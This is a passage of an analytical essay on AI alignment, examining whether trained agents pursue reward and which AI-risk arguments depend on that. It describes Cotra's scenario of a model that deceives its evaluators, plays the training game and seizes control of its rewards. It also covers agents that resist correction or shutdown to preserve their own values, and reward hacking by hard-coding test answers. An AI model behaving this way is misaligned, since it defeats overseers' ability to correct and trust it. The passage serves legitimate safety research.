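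### Optimised for reward and optimal for reward

Some people who replied to Turner accepted his distinction but denied that it was new. Hubinger pointed out that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had already separated the objective that training improves from any objective that the trained system pursues. He said the paper was explicit that nobody knows how to train an agent that optimises a specified reward function. Turner replied that few researchers had incorporated the point into the rest of their reasoning.

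Richard Ngo suggested a change of vocabulary. Researchers should talk about the algorithm's optimisation target or the policy's, and avoid "the agent's optimisation target", which could mean either. Another participant in the debate noted that people also confuse a policy "optimised for" reward, meaning that training adjusted it to earn more, with one that is "optimal for" reward, meaning that no policy earns more. A policy can have either property without aiming at reward:

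| Policy | Optimised for reward | Optimal for reward | Aims at reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always go down" in the first corridor | yes | yes | no |
| The agent that avoids the blueberry | yes | no | no |
| The recurrent network with two levers | yes | close to it, if training works well | perhaps |
| An agent that wants reward but plans badly | yes | no | yes |

Policy gradient methods optimise expected return more directly than DQN does during training, but the agent DQN produces is better described as aiming at return, because it chooses the action with the highest predicted return. This may be partly why AI risk researchers in the mid-2010s thought of trained agents as reward maximisers. DQN and AlphaGo were the most famous systems of the time, and both chose actions partly by comparing estimated values. Still, a DQN agent aims at reward only in a limited way, because its estimates would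 stay the same if someone moved the reward after training.

The word "reward" causes similar confusion in discussions of reward hacking. Turner's follow-up distinguishes an AI that finds unintended ways to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests, from one that tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He regards the first as common and the second as nearly absent so far. He counts 8 cases of tampering in 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment that gave a Claude model opportunities to modify its own reward function. That count would not include a model that takes ordinary actions because it expects them to be rewarded, and Turner acknowledges that nobody can yet test for this reliably.

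### Arguments that need a near-perfect maximiser

Few arguments about AI risk require training to find the reward-maximising policy, but some come close. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* (2020) describes a reinforcement learning agent that takes over the world, removes everyone who could interfere, and gives itself maximal reward from then on. The paper's definition of such an agent applies only "insofar as the RL algorithm is able to maximize expected reward".

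*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a more detailed argument about an advanced agent that has to learn what its goal is. If people send the agent a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, two hypotheses fit its experience equally well. One is that its goal is that state of the world, and the other is that its goal is the sending of the reward itself. Nothing the agent observes can rule out the second hypothesis as long as the state and the reward always occur together.

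The agent may then benefit from testing which hypothesis is true. Suppose it gives the second hypothesis a 10% probability, normally earns 0.8 per step, and could earn 1 per step by controlling the signal. If the test means giving up one step's reward, the agent loses at most 0.8. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.2 per step, or 200 over the next 1,000 steps, so the expected gain is about 20. Even an imperfect planner could see that the test is worthwhile.

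An agent has to care about reward to pursue it. A reply to *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a forum post about a paper by Cohen and colleagues, gives the example of a monk who realises that narcotics would be more rewarding than any meditation. The monk may still refuse them because they would redirect his goals away from what he values now. Cohen and colleagues reach their conclusion "given a few assumptions", and their agent plans towards a goal that it infers from its rewards. Turner objects that ordinary training may not produce such an agent.

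The most extreme conclusion also requires very thorough maximisation. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. But if an agent already had a 99.9% chance of keeping the maximum reward forever, all further precautions combined could raise its expected return by only about 0.1%. A perfect maximiser would take those precautions, however much they harmed everyone else. Training often stops well short of the optimum, so it gives us little reason to expect an agent to pursue the last 0.1%. The argument would be much stronger if developers built an agent that explicitly searches for the plan with the most reward.

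The argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) requires only the weaker assumption that training gets closer to the optimum with more resources. Berseth's finding that larger networks can fall further behind their own best experience is evidence against steady progress towards the optimum, but it is compatible with systems becoming more capable as resources increase.

### Arguments that need steady selection

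In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgements. Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if the company races to build the most powerful models it can, this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can transform science, and the company takes only basic safety measures.

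In Cotra's argument, Alex learns a great deal about its own training, including the psychology of its evaluators. The evaluators make systematic mistakes, so Alex can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. For example, it might tell them what they already believe, or neglect a rare but serious risk that they would not notice. Training therefore favours what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means doing whatever looks best to the evaluators, even when it conflicts with what they intend. Once Alex is powerful enough, seizing control of its rewards would earn more than continuing to please people.

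Obvious safety measures may not remove this incentive. More careful evaluators would catch more deception, but Alex would still benefit from finding what they miss. If the company punishes every bad action it discovers, it also rewards Alex for recognising when it would be caught. According to Cotra, straightforward honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if no situation in training rewarded deception. That case corresponds to the last row of the table above, where the evaluator makes no mistakes and neither behaviour has an advantage.

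The argument needs deception to increase reward often enough, and training to respond to that often enough, but it doesn't need training to find the best possible policy. Cotra accepts that gradient descent may be suboptimal in many ways, but doubts that it will be "suboptimal in the particular ways that would be most convenient to us". The experiments on deep networks give this doubt some support, since PPO's returns rose over whole runs even though many single updates went the wrong way, and the argument needs only an overall tendency of that kind.

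However, updates can systematically move away from higher return when the reward depends on the policy, and a Q-learning agent may have no incentive to avoid interruptions if its programmer records them in a certain way. Anyone arguing from steady selection therefore has to say which behaviour gets more reward, whether the model tries it during training, and whether the algorithm used would strengthen it. They also have to explain why the behaviour would continue in new situations. Training could teach Alex to flatter its evaluators without giving it any wish to control its rewards, so the claim that playing the training game would lead to a takeover for the sake of reward needs a separate defence.

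Researchers add another kind of selection. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* argues that people choose algorithms and designs because they earn high reward, even if no single update rule aims at the optimum. In the post's discussion, Turner doubted that this pressure is strong enough to produce policies that care about reward. He is probably right if researchers choose among only a few designs, but their choices can still favour systems that earn more reward for reasons other than caring about it.

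Stopping short of the optimum can even make the outcome worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward. They show that narrowing the reward function or overlooking fine distinctions usually doesn't make a proxy unhackable. For an example of the harm, suppose that a coding model can follow three policies:

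| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a partly working program | 5 | 5 |
| Hard-codes the answers to most of the tests | 6 | 1 |
| Writes a fully working program | 10 | 10 |

If training starts at the first policy and stops at the second, the proxy return rises but the true return falls from 5 to 1. Reaching the optimum would have given the users what they wanted. In other cases the policy with the highest proxy return is the most harmful one, so it is better not to reach it. We can't tell which case we are in just from knowing that training stopped short of the optimum.

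### Arguments that need neither

Cotra also considers the possibility that Alex never comes to care about reward. Its motives might instead be a complicated mixture left over from training, much as people want companionship and prestige rather than reproductive success itself. Cotra still expects Alex to seek control, because people would be using rewards to change its motives and would decide which copies of it keep running. Alex could better achieve almost any long-term aim if nobody had these powers.

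Turner's essay makes a similar point, which he credits to his collaborator Quintin Pope. An AI that doesn't value reward would probably still want to control the reward button, to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. The agent that avoids the blueberry is a mild version of this. It earns 1 where it could earn 100 because it has found a way to resist its own training. A developer who wanted it to collect blueberries could not correct it by offering a larger reward. Byrnes made the same point about his own example of an agent that avoids exploring. He was glad that such an agent might never become obsessed with reward, but worried that it could lock in its values before they matched what its programmers wanted.

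An agent whose aims are unrelated to reward could look like a reward maximiser throughout training. If it understands that low reward leads training to change it, it may earn high reward to avoid being changed. High reward in training would then be evidence of its abilities but only weak evidence of its aims. Cotra adds that if Alex tried to take control too early and failed, a large negative reward might teach it only to wait for a better opportunity.

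These arguments also depend on demanding conditions, namely that the agent has long-term aims, an accurate understanding of its situation and enough ability to act on both. Weak optimisation could prevent some of this by leaving the agent less capable, which can make it safer, as in the setting that Marklund and colleagues analysed. But an agent can fall far short of the maximum reward on its training tasks and still be very capable. It could have missed that reward through incompetence, through a harmless habit or because it was pursuing something else.
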